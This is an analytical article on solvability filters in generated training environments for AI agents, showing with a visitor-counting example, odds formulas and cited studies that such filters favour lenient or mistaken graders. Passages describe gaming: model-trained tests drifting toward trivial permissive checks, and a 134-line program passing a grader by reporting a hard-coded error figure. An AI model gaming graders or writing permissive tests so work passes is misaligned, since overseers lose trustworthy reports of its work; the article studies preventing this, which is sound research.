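# Solvability filters in generated training environments and their bias toward lenient graders

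## How generated environments are built, graded and filtered

A training environment for an AI agent consists of a task, a simulated workplace to do it in, and a program that scores the result. Developers use environments for reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People used to write most environments by hand or adapt them from software projects, which is slow. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg et al., 2026) reports that existing benchmarks for command-line work contain hundreds of tasks at most, too few for this kind of training. Language models now generate thousands of environments.

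Some generated environments are broken, and nobody reads them all. Many pipelines therefore apply a solvability filter, which keeps an environment only if some solution passes its scoring program. The filter removes tasks that no agent could pass, but it may also favour scoring programs loose enough to pass flawed work. Training would then reward the agent for that work.

### The parts and the order of writing

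The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of hidden states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a rule for what the agent then observes, a reward function that returns a number, and a factor that discounts later rewards. Generated environments implement most of this as files: an instruction, a starting state (usually a container, an isolated system with its own files and programs), the tools the agent may use, and a grader. The grader is the code that determines whether a submission passes, and it serves as the reward function. Papers also call it a verifier, a checker or a test suite. Most pipelines add a reference solution, also called the oracle or gold solution, which is presumed correct and hidden from the agent.

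*SETA* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) shows one generated task in detail, based on a Stack Overflow question about dates in Java. The agent gets a table of ten timestamped events and a Java program that should count them by month. It has to fix two planted bugs: a wrong date pattern that crashes the program, and months numbered from zero. The reference solution is a shell script that replaces the two faulty lines and reruns the program. The grader is a Python file whose tests check, among other things, that the report has five lines, that April 2011 shows three events and that the counts add up to ten.

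Pipelines write these parts in different orders, and the order determines how much the writer of the reference solution knew about the grader, and vice versa. In SETA, one agent turns the source question into a draft, and a second agent writes the container recipe, instruction, reference solution and tests. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) starts from data and builds tools on top of it, and then the agent proposes a task together with a solution function and a verification function. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), separate agents write the tests and the reference solution without seeing each other's output. *HERA* (2026) sets the grading rules before any solution exists, then uses a separate solver's successful run as the reference. When the source is a real code change, as in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the reference patch comes directly from the human developer's edit, and the model writes only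 the task description, the predicted environment and the test commands.

### Four graders for one task

Suppose a model generates this task: read a web server log and write the number of unique visitors per day, in UTC, to a JSON file. A visitor is a distinct network address. The log has four lines, all stamped in a time zone five hours behind UTC:

- visitor A, 1 March, 12:00
- visitor B, 1 March, 23:40
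- visitor B, 2 March, 09:00
- visitor A, 2 March, 10:15

The late visit on 1 March falls on 2 March in UTC, so the correct answer is one visitor on 1 March and two on 2 March. An agent that forgets to convert the times gets two and two. An agent that converts them but counts requests instead of visitors gets one and three. Both wrong files have the correct dates, and whole numbers where the counts belong. They are near-miss submissions, which are plausible but flawed work that a good grader must reject.

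Four graders that a model might plausibly write for the task:

- **Vacuous.** The code loads the file if there is one and an empty dictionary otherwise, then loops over the entries to check that each key is a date and each value a whole number. With no file the loop has nothing to check, and the grader passes.
- **Partly lenient.** The code insists that the file exists, has the two expected dates as keys and whole numbers as values. It never looks at what the numbers are.
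- **Sound.** The code recomputes the counts from the log, in UTC, and compares them with the file's contents.
- **Over-strict.** The code recomputes the counts too, but compares the file's text with a version that lists the newest day first. The instruction says nothing about order.

| Submission | Vacuous | Partly lenient | Sound | Over-strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file at all | pass | fail | fail | fail |
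| Times not converted (2, 2) | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Requests counted (1, 3) | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Correct, oldest day first | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Correct, newest day first | pass | pass | pass | pass |

A false acceptance is a pass for a wrong submission. The table has five, three under the vacuous grader and two under the partly lenient one. A false rejection is a fail for a correct submission. The table has one, where the over-strict grader fails the file that lists the oldest day first. A grader is lenient if it accepts some flawed submissions. A lenient grader is vacuous if it accepts even a trivial submission, which does none of the task, and partly lenient if it rejects trivial submissions. The same grader can produce both false acceptances and false rejections, for instance by checking the key order and ignoring the counts.

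Real graders go wrong in the same ways. Shen and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must archive a set of projects and write a JSON report. The instruction describes the report's contents in ordinary prose, but the tests require particular names, such as "archived_successfully" for one count and "ok" for a status. On each of five attempts, GPT-5.4 chose other sensible names and failed the same two tests. *T1* (2026) calls this fault a hidden requirement, and its pipeline rejects any task that has one. Other graders are too lenient. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped 35 of the hand-built Terminal-Bench tasks from their benchmark because the code that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

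*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that false rejections of correct work can slow learning but do not reward failure, whereas false acceptances may reinforce the outputs the grader is meant to catch. A filter that reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances would therefore be a poor trade, even if total errors fell.

### Why pipelines filter for solvability

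An environment that no agent can pass costs compute and teaches nothing. The reason is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training algorithm behind several of these projects. GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt *i* an advantage, which *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) writes as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r_i is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. If one attempt in eight passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task adds nothing to the update.

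The eight attempts still have to run, and each may need its own container and dozens of commands. Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a worse model will both fail more problems outright and score lower. Regardless of that correlation, groups in which every attempt fails have zero advantage. Groups in which every attempt passes also have zero advantage, which is why some pipelines also remove tasks that are too easy.

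A model may fail every attempt at a task because the task is impossible (a file is missing, say, or the instruction contradicts itself), because the grader is too strict, or because the model is too weak. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, but some of those problems began to yield a learning signal once a stronger teacher gave guidance. Rewards alone don't distinguish a broken environment from a hard one, so a pipeline needs other evidence that a solution exists.

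### A stored reference or a solver model

A stored reference solution is the kind of evidence that takes less compute to check, because one run is enough. The pipeline starts a fresh copy of the environment, runs the reference, runs the grader and keeps the environment if the grader passes the result. The task can be as hard as the writer of the reference can solve, but this writer often knows things that the agent attempting the task will not. SETA's archiving task passed the check because the same agent had written the tests and the solution, and had used the same names in both.

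The other kind of filter uses a solver model, which receives only what the trained agent will receive. The pipeline lets the solver try *k* times and keeps the environment if at least one attempt passes (pass@k). This tests the instruction as well as the grader, so it may catch hidden requirements. However, it requires up to *k* full attempts per candidate and discards good tasks that the solver finds too hard. If a solver succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, 16 attempts will produce at least one success only 56% of the time, so the filter will discard nearly half of such good tasks.

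Some pipelines check tasks with both a reference solution and model attempts. In DeepSeek's pipeline, the agent edits the solution or the verification function until the solution passes. The pipeline then keeps only tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 solves at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. In *CrossEnv* (2026), the reference solution must pass on replay and at least two of five independent attempts must succeed. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) checks that the grader returns 0 on the initial database and 1 after the reference solution has run. GPT-5 mini then attempts each task 20 times, and the pipeline accepts only tasks whose pass rate is within a target band, which is 80% to 100% for the easiest tier.

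### Envs-FORGE and Endless Terminals

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies only on the stored reference solution. It starts with 100 existing terminal tasks and uses the current model's attempts to estimate how often it passes each one. An optimiser then picks one of six ways to change the task, aiming for a pass rate near one half. The new version can be harder, easier or merely different, and can use the same skills or neighbouring ones. A language model rewrites all five parts of the task together: the instruction, data files, reference solution, tests and container.

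The prompt forbids hidden test requirements. In one published example, a task about merging contact lists became a harder task whose output must be sorted by email address in ascending order, and the new instruction states that order. If the order had appeared only in the tests, the grader would have been too strict in the same way as the grader that requires the newest day first.

The pipeline checks file structure, prompt length and overlap with evaluation tasks, then builds the container, runs the reference solution and runs the tests. The environment enters the training pool only if the reference solution earns reward 1. Failed candidates can go back for repair. The run continued until 100 environments had passed, which took 291 generation attempts. Wu and colleagues claim only that the reward "certifies internal task consistency". The acceptance rule doesn't require the tests to fail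 before the reference solution runs, so a vacuous grader could satisfy it.

Endless Terminals has no stored reference. Its pipeline first randomly draws a task category, a complexity level and a scenario. A model then writes an instruction and a private section that holds exact file contents and expected results. For the visitor-counting task, the private section would contain the log and the correct counts. Next, the model writes a container recipe and tests that check the starting state, for example by confirming that the log is in place. If those tests fail, the model is given the output and tries again, for up to three rounds.

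The next step is the grader, a further set of tests that check the finished task. Gandhi and colleagues require these tests to fail on the initial state, which removes a grader that passes when the JSON file is missing. Finally, OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. About half of all candidates fail at this step, leaving 3,255 tasks.

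Gandhi and colleagues interpret the discarded half as a mix of underspecified or invalid tasks and tasks beyond o3's ability, and they acknowledge that the filter caps the difficulty of the surviving tasks. They also report that o3 solved roughly half of the surviving tasks on all 16 attempts. A perfect score could equally come from an easy task with a sound grader or from a partly lenient grader. If o3 forgot to convert the log's times on every attempt, for example, a grader that checks only keys and types would still record 16 passes. The filter can also keep a task with an over-strict grader, because the task survives if even one attempt happens to list the newest day first.

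Both pipelines decide whether to keep an environment based on whether a solution passes the grader, but a pass shows only that the solution and the grader agree. In the visitor-counting task with a stored reference, the sound, partly lenient and vacuous graders all pass a reference that converts the times properly. If the reference omits the conversion, the sound grader fails it and the pipeline discards the environment, while the partly lenient grader passes it and the environment stays. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the reference and grader are both right or the grader is too lenient to detect an error in the reference.

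## Why a passing reference favours lenient graders

Lenient graders pass some flawed references as well as the correct ones, so they survive the solvability filter more often than sound graders.

How much more often this happens depends on q, the probability that the reference is correct, and f, the probability that a partly lenient grader accepts a flawed reference. The partly lenient grader for the visitor-counting task doesn't check the counts, so if eight in ten flawed references get only the counts wrong, f is 0.8.

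### The odds after a pass

Suppose that sound and partly lenient graders both accept every correct reference, and that a reference is equally likely to be correct whichever kind of grader comes with it. (In practice one model often writes both and may make the same mistake in each, which raises f.) Then:

P(pass | sound) = q

P(pass | partly lenient) = q + (1 − q)f

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the grader is partly lenient rather than sound by the ratio of these probabilities:

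[q + (1 − q)f] / q = 1 + f(1 − q)/q

The term f(1 − q)/q is the number of flawed references that a partly lenient grader passes for each correct one. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.8 it equals 0.8, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.8. A vacuous grader accepts every flawed reference, so f = 1 and the factor is 1/q, which is 2 here.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves a general form of this result. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by β/α, where β is the probability that the check accepts a correct candidate and α is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Usually the candidate is a program and the check is a test suite, but in the solvability filter the candidate is the grader and the check is the reference. The reference passes a sound grader with probability β = 0.5 and a partly lenient one with probability α = 0.9, which gives a ratio of about 0.56. Because this ratio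 is below 1, a pass is evidence that the grader is partly lenient rather than sound.

### A pool of 100 graders

The formula compares only two kinds of grader, but real pools contain others. An invented example is a pool of 100 candidate environments, each with its own grader and reference. Thirty graders are so strict that they accept nothing, 40 are sound, 20 are partly lenient with f = 0.8, and 10 are vacuous. In each group, half of the references are correct.

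| Grader | Candidates | Pass with a correct reference | Pass with a flawed reference | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-strict | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Partly lenient | 20 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Vacuous | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 13 | 48 |

Lenient graders, counting both partly lenient and vacuous ones, make up 30 of the 100 candidates and 28 of the 48 survivors, so their share rises from 30% to 58.3%.

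Part of that rise is harmless. If the filter removed only the 30 over-strict graders, lenient graders would be 30 of 70, or 42.9%, and the pool would lose no sound graders. Pipelines use the filter for this purpose. *LegoEnv* (2026), which builds environments from reusable modules, has one admission rule that requires every assertion in the grader to hold after the reference has run, to exclude graders that nothing can satisfy. The remaining 15 points of the rise come from flawed references, which cause the filter to remove 20 sound graders but only 2 lenient ones.

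*Veritas* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids models from writing graders that are always true or always false. A solvability filter enforces only the ban on graders that are always false. Yin and colleagues similarly argue that when models test their own graders, solutions that a check already allows cannot challenge that check.

The invented pool probably overstates how many over-strict graders a stored reference removes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks from GitHub in which the original developer's fix had already passed every grader. Two language models examined each test, and a test counted as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that followed the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had at least one faulty test. These graders accept the reference and reject other correct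 work, so the reference check cannot detect them. Similarly, *Beam Model Technical Report* calls reference scripts necessary but not sufficient because they do not always follow the solution paths an agent may find.

Filtering with a solver model removes more of the over-strict graders. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks a small model failed on all eight attempts, but in only 20% of those it solved on some attempts.

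Thirteen of the 48 survivors (27%) have a wrong reference, compared with 50% before the filter. Of these 13, 8 have partly lenient graders and 5 have vacuous ones. The filter has improved the references but raised the share of lenient graders. This helps a developer who wants worked solutions for a model to imitate, but may not help one who wants graders for reinforcement learning.

Sound graders are hard to recover from the 52 discarded environments because the pipeline's only information about each one is that the reference failed. Of these environments, 30 have over-strict graders, 20 have sound ones and 2 have partly lenient ones. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, faced this ambiguity when they added tests to a collection of programming-contest problems and reran human submissions. A new failure could mean an invalid test, a mislabelled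 solution or an unsuitable problem. They filtered all three and kept 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

Software engineers made a similar choice before anyone generated environments at scale. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes a tool that discards every generated test that fails on its first run, because the tool cannot distinguish a bug in the code from a wrong assertion in the test. The rule suits Meta's purpose of detecting later changes to existing behaviour. In a training environment, the same rule would discard a test that exposes a bug in the reference solution and keep one that expects the buggy behaviour.

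The survival rate is also not enough to determine how many survivors are lenient. In *FACET* (2026), a pipeline for terminal tasks, 38% of the tasks that entered validation passed on the first attempt, before any repair. The invented pool would keep the same 38% if q were 0.28, and 71% of its survivors would be lenient. A pool of 60 sound and 40 over-strict graders would also keep 38% if q were 0.64, but none of its survivors would be lenient.

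### Why hard tasks have the strongest bias

Changing q while leaving the 100 graders as they are gives these expected numbers:

| q | Odds factor, partly lenient against sound | Sound survivors | Lenient survivors | Lenient share | Survivors with a wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 36 | 29.6 | 45.1% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 20 | 28 | 58.3% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 4 | 26.4 | 86.8% | 23.4 |

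The number of lenient graders that survive the filter hardly changes, but the number of sound ones falls from 36 to 4, because a sound grader survives only if the reference is correct. On hard tasks, the model that writes the reference makes more mistakes, so q is low and the filter discards most of the sound graders.

Pipeline designers want hard tasks, since a task the agent always solves produces no learning signal. *BenchEvolver* (2026), which evolves coding tasks from existing ones, first checks that the statement, reference and tests agree, and then accepts a candidate only if it is harder for the target model than the task it came from. This order matters because, if easy and hard candidates pass through the filter together, most of the sound graders that survive belong to easy tasks, and a later selection for difficulty removes them.

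*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that tasks can become much harder under a solvability filter. The pipeline lengthens the reference solution of an existing task, updates the grader and instruction to match, and uses the accepted tasks as seeds for the next round. Over 15 rounds, the median reference solution grew from 67 lines to 374, and the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%. Yet between 74.5% and 81.5% of candidates passed validation in every round.

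If the references had become unreliable as quickly as the solver did, and the graders had stayed the same, the survival rate should have fallen. In the invented pool it drops from 66% at q = 0.9 to 30% at q = 0.1. Most references may have stayed correct, because each round adds a little to a script that already works (a median of 22 lines in the last round), or the graders may have become easier to satisfy. The pipeline also repairs some failed candidates, which complicates the comparison. The median share of the instruction's requirements that the tests reflect rose from 42% to 57%, which suggests that the graders did not loosen. Even so, the tests in a typical late task leave about two in five requirements unchecked, so a flawed reference could still pass.

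Difficulty also raises the proportion of wrong solutions among those that pass. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and resubmitted them to LeetCode's judge. The judge found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Weaker tests on hard problems might explain the doubling, but it could also happen with equally strict tests. If the tests accept all correct solutions and 37.5% of wrong ones at both levels, the proportion of wrong solutions among those that pass rises from 20% to 40% when the share of all solutions that are correct falls from 60% to 36%.

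Methods that compare many solutions with many tests also work poorly when most solutions are wrong. CodeT selects code by looking for large groups of generated programs that pass the same generated tests. *B4* (2024) proves that CodeT may work badly unless the generated programs are sufficiently likely to be correct. *EvolveCoder* (2026) removes any test that fewer than 10% of candidate programs pass, on the grounds that the test is probably wrong. This rule is reasonable when many candidates are correct, but if nearly all of them mishandle the same corner case, it removes the test that would have caught the error.

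### When the bias is weaker or stronger

At q = 1, the filter is no longer biased against sound graders, because there are no flawed references for them to reject. The lenient share still rises to 42.9% in the example, because the filter removes the over-strict graders. Even references supplied with existing problems do not reach q = 1. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) tried to generate tests for about 32,500 contest problems from existing collections, and for 6.62% of them every solution presumed correct turned out to be wrong.

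At f = 0, partly lenient and sound graders survive equally often. A lenient grader can still have an f near zero, for instance if it misses only mistakes that a model writing references rarely makes. The value of f therefore depends on the mistakes in the references as well as on the grader's code. Vacuous graders keep their advantage whatever f is, because they accept all flawed references.

The bias is stronger when otherwise sound graders sometimes reject correct work. If sound and partly lenient graders accept a correct reference with probability s, the odds factor becomes 1 + f(1 − q)/(sq). *CLI-Universe* reports that the official solutions to Terminal-Bench 2's hand-built tasks passed its pipeline's generated tests on 91% of sampled tasks, which gives a rough value for s. With s = 0.91, q = 0.5 and f = 0.8, the factor rises only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.88.

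The change could be larger on hard tasks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied language models that judge answers directly, without running test code. As problems became harder, the models accepted fewer correct answers but did not get consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. Some of the false rejections occurred because the judging models worked out their own reference answers and made mistakes. If code graders behave the same way, s and q fall together. At q = 0.1, lowering s from 1 to 0.5 raises the factor from 8.2 to 15.4.

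The bias weakens if partly lenient graders reject correct work more often than sound graders do. A grader that requires one order of keys and ignores the counts may well reject a correct reference. At q = 0.9 and f = 0.8, partly lenient graders lose their whole advantage if they reject about one correct reference in eleven. At q = 0.5 and the same f, they would have to reject four in five. The predicted bias is therefore much harder to cancel on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where it is small anyway.

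Treating q as one number for the whole pool is also a simplification. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that the best solution from one model, R1-0528, passed every test on 24% of the paper's synthetic contest problems but less than a fifth of the tests on 13%. Reference writers' success probably varies as much from task to task.

If q varies but easy and hard tasks have the same mix of graders, the overall result depends only on the average q. Suppose q is 0.9 for half of the invented tasks and 0.1 for the other half. The filter still leaves 20 sound and 28 lenient graders, but 18 of the 20 sound ones belong to easy tasks. Lenient graders make up 45.1% of the survivors on easy tasks and 86.8% on hard ones, a difference that an average over the whole pool would hide.

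The total changes if the mix of graders differs between easy and hard tasks. If 30 of the 40 sound graders are on easy tasks, 15 of the 20 partly lenient ones are on hard tasks, and the vacuous graders are evenly divided, the lenient share after filtering is 49.3%. This is below the 58.3% calculated from the average, because most sound graders then have reliable references. If the sound and partly lenient graders are distributed the other way round, the share is 70.6%. The first arrangement seems more plausible, since a task that is hard to solve is often hard to grade. If it holds, the single-q calculation overstates the bias for the pool as a whole, although hard tasks remain the worst affected.

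### Share, number and overall quality

Under the assumptions of the example, the filter raises the share of lenient graders at every value of q. It can fail to raise that share if lenient graders reject enough correct references, as in the case of the strict key order.

The filter cannot raise the number of lenient graders, because it only discards graders. In the example, the number falls from 30 to 28. Repair after a failed check can add lenient graders, because rewriting a sound grader until a flawed reference passes makes that grader lenient.

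Training the model that writes the tests can also increase the number of lenient tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding tests for passing all correct programs encourages trivial or overly permissive tests. Its own reward also depends on how many incorrect programs a test rejects. *Sci-CoE* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a verifier trained only to agree with solutions drifts towards trivial format checks. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) calls this outcome "permissiveness collapse" and proposes a reward that is zero for any test that every program passes. Like a filter, a reward for acceptance favours lenient tests, but training on it also changes the tests the model writes later.

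In *EVOSYN*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) began with a rule that has the same preference, ranking a generated test higher when more solutions pass it. They acknowledged that a test every solution passes is probably uninformative, and used an evolutionary search to find better rules. The best rule scores a test by the average quality of the solutions that pass it minus that of the solutions that fail it, where a solution's quality is the fraction of tests it passes. The share of problems on which this rule agreed with human-written tests was over 10 percentage points higher than for the starting rule.

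Whether the filter makes the pool worse overall depends on q and on how one compares the different faults. One measure is the share of sound graders, which is 40% in the example before filtering. The filter raises this share to 41.7% at q = 0.5, because it removes the over-strict graders, and to 54.9% at q = 0.9, but lowers it to 13.2% at q = 0.1.

Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, give a formula for the point at which the change turns negative. Their system generates programs and tests together and updates its belief in each from the results. A pass raises the belief in a test only if

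b(1 − α − β + γ) > γ − β

where b is the probability that the program is correct. The other three terms are probabilities of misleading passes: α that a correct program passes an invalid test, β that a wrong program passes a valid test, and γ that a wrong program passes an invalid test. To apply this to the 100 graders, count the 60 that are not sound as invalid. Half of them accept a correct reference, so α = 0.5. Sound graders accept no flawed reference, so β = 0. The invalid ones accept a flawed reference with probability 26/60, so γ is about 0.433. The threshold is then 0.46. If fewer than 46% of the references are correct, the filter lowers the share of sound graders.

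That measure counts an over-strict grader and a lenient one as equally bad, but they affect training differently. Zhang and colleagues traced the SWE-Gym tasks that had faulty tests and that the small model had never solved. These tasks made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts during training but only 0.9% of the groups that produced any learning signal. Removing them saves compute but barely changes the learning signal, so any further benefit has to come from the environments that replace them.

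In this example, a developer with room for 100 environments and no filter would get 40 sound graders, 30 lenient ones and 30 that accept nothing. The filter removes the 30 useless graders, and the developer fills their places with other candidates that pass, assuming there are enough. At q = 0.9, the developer ends up with about 55 sound and 45 lenient graders, so the 30 places are split equally between the two kinds. At q = 0.5, there are about 42 sound and 58 lenient graders, so nearly all of the 30 places go to lenient ones. At q = 0.1, there are about 13 sound and 87 lenient graders, because lenient ones take all 30 places and also replace 27 of the 40 sound graders.

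## Mistakes that the reference and the grader share

The odds formula assumes that a reference is equally likely to be correct whichever kind of grader comes with it. When one model writes both the reference and the grader, it can build the same misreading of the instruction into both. In the visitor-counting task, a model that overlooks the words "in UTC" may write a reference and a grader that both count visitors by local date. Both get two visitors for each day, so the environment passes the solvability filter. The grader compares every count exactly, so a reviewer who looks for missing checks will find none.

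### The chance that a grader accepts its own reference

Whether a flawed reference survives depends on the grader written for it, whatever the average looseness of graders in the pool. The relevant probability is

a = P(grader accepts the reference | reference is flawed)

A flawed reference may contain any of several mistakes m, so

a = Σ_m P(reference contains m | reference is flawed) × P(grader accepts m | reference contains m)

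If the reference and the grader err independently, the last factor is the share of all graders that accept m. The factor is larger if they tend to err together.

Suppose a model generates 100 versions of the visitor-counting task. Every grader recomputes the counts and compares them exactly, and the only possible mistake is to use local dates. The model makes this mistake in 30 references and 30 graders. In the "mostly shared" column, the grader repeats the reference's mistake 80% of the time.

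| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts correct | 49 | 64 |
| Only the reference wrong | 21 | 6 |
| Only the grader wrong | 21 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 24 |
| Survivors | 58 | 88 |
| Wrong graders among survivors | 15.5% | 27.3% |

In both columns, 30% of the graders accept a file based on local dates, so the graders are equally lenient on average. The columns differ in the value of a, which is 0.3 in the first, where mistakes are independent, and 0.8 in the second, where they are mostly shared. The filter halves the share of wrong graders in the first column but barely changes it in the second.

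The difference grows when there are many ways to go wrong. If the same 30% were spread evenly over ten mistakes, each leading to different counts, an independent reference and grader would make the same mistake in only about one environment in 100. Less than 2% of the surviving environments would then have wrong graders. Exact comparison catches most independent mistakes because two unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same file, but it can't catch a mistake that the reference and the grader share.

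Shared mistakes can also weaken the bias towards wrong graders. If the model mistakenly uses local dates in 70 of the 100 references and 70 of the 100 graders, and the mistakes are independent, 49 wrong graders and 9 sound ones survive the filter, so 84.5% of the survivors are wrong. If 64 environments have the mistake in both the reference and the grader and 24 have it in neither, 72.7% of the survivors are wrong. The more often the reference and the grader match, the closer the surviving mix is to the one the model wrote, and if they always match, the filter removes nothing.

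The pass rate is a poor indicator of which case applies. In the table, shared mistakes raise it from 58% to 88%, so a developer who picks the model with the highest pass rate may pick the one that most often repeats its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found something similar in medicine in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They asked ten models to produce outputs with a given property and then to judge whether those outputs had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed mistakes. This is a correlation across ten models, and it may not carry over to code.

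### A loose grader or a wrong one

A flawed reference that uses local dates passes both the partly lenient grader, which ignores the counts, and the grader that expects local dates.

| Submission | Partly lenient grader | Local-date grader |
|---|---|---|
| Times not converted (2, 2) | pass | pass |
| Requests counted (1, 3) | pass | fail |
| Correct (1, 2) | pass | fail |

The partly lenient grader would pass the filter even with a correct reference, while the local-date grader passes only if the reference contains the same mistake. The local-date grader is more harmful in training because it gives zero to an agent that follows the instruction and one to an agent that ignores the time zone.

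A solver model gives limited protection because one passing attempt is enough to keep the environment. If the solver forgets the conversion in one attempt in five, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will make this mistake and pass. The pipeline would then record a pass rate of about 20% and might classify the task as usefully hard.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that had both defects. Its tasks require agents to revive old software or rebuild industrial programs from specifications. The grader for one task, a fluid-dynamics solver, was loose and gave full marks to a 134-line program with no simulation grid. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported a hard-coded zero for an error measure. The grader read this number from the program's report without recomputing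 it.

In another task, the reference program had an error in the delay between scans, the repeated cycles in which control software reads its inputs and updates its outputs. The grader's expected answers came from that program's output, so checking the reference against the grader compared the program with itself, and the two always agreed. The error contradicted a worked example in the specification, but nobody noticed it until three models produced byte-identical logs that ran one scan ahead of the reference.

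Agreement among models is a reason to investigate the reference, but the reference may still be correct. In a different task, four candidates agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was correct. The code that generated the reference answer had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, a step missing from the grading code.

Liu and colleagues logged 28 grader defects and had first blamed the model in all but one case. Of the 28 defects, 24 caused the grader to reject correct work and two caused it to accept incorrect work. This imbalance may arise partly because researchers are more likely to investigate a strong model's unexplained failure than an undeserved pass, which looks like success.

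### How the order of writing creates shared mistakes

A mistake can reach both parts by different routes, depending on what each writer had in view.

| Order of writing | How a mistake reaches both parts |
|---|---|
| Tests derived from the reference's output | The tests copy whatever the reference got wrong |
| Reference written to satisfy the tests | The reference copies whatever the tests got wrong |
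| Both written from the instruction | Both writers misread the same words or stumble on the same case |
| Both written from privileged ground truth | An error in the ground truth enters both |

If a pipeline runs the reference and stores its output as the expected result, a equals 1 for any reference that gives the same output each time. The dependence is weaker if a model writes the tests after reading the reference's code, because the model can still detect that the code contradicts the instruction.

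To measure how often models fail to notice errors in code, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, 2024) gave 11 models programming tasks from three benchmarks. The prompts included correct code, incorrect code or no code. The incorrect code passed 34.8% of the tests written from it alone and 26.3% of the tests written from correct code. Because a faulty program can legitimately pass a test that checks an input it handles properly, the difference between the two figures is the better measure of the incorrect code's influence.

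The effect on the tests themselves was larger. When tests were written from the task description alone, about 72% were right, meaning that the benchmark's own solution passed them. Adding correct code raised this to 73.9%, while adding incorrect code lowered it to 47.1%. Nearly all of GPT-4's wrong tests written from a description and incorrect code had a valid input but a wrong expected output.

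Huang and colleagues also found that incorrect code affected models less when they had written it themselves. The accuracy gap between correct and incorrect code averaged 17.1 percentage points for code from elsewhere and 8.5 for the testing model's own code. Perhaps a model's tests already contain the mistakes it tends to make, so seeing those mistakes in code changes the tests less. The gap for a model's own code varied widely, from −52 to 41 points across models and benchmarks.

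That study's models are now old, but Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found the same effect in newer ones, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They had five models write programs for three benchmarks and kept faulty programs that failed at most half of the benchmark's tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a fresh one with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone.

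Giving the models both the description and the code raised detection by an average of only 1.9 points over the code alone, which suggests that they relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, did not close the gap either. With the self-questioning prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but detected fewer faults.

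The likely cause is the expected outputs. Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than the other tests, even though in many cases they exposed a difference between the faulty and correct programs less frequently. The other tests reached the faulty behaviour but seem to have recorded it as the expected output.

If a pipeline used these tests as graders, up to 86% of the faulty programs would pass as references in the first case and up to 75% in the second. These are upper limits because some programs would fail a test that was itself wrong. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary mistakes, because Konstantinou and colleagues selected the hardest fault to detect for each task. Still, tests written without seeing the code miss most of these faults.

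When the tests are written first and the writer of the reference can read them, mistakes in the tests can end up in the reference. A test that wrongly expects two visitors on each day leads the writer to use local dates, even if the instruction alone would have led to a correct solution. The pass then shows only that the tests can be satisfied. Tests that ignore the counts neither cause mistakes in the reference nor catch them.

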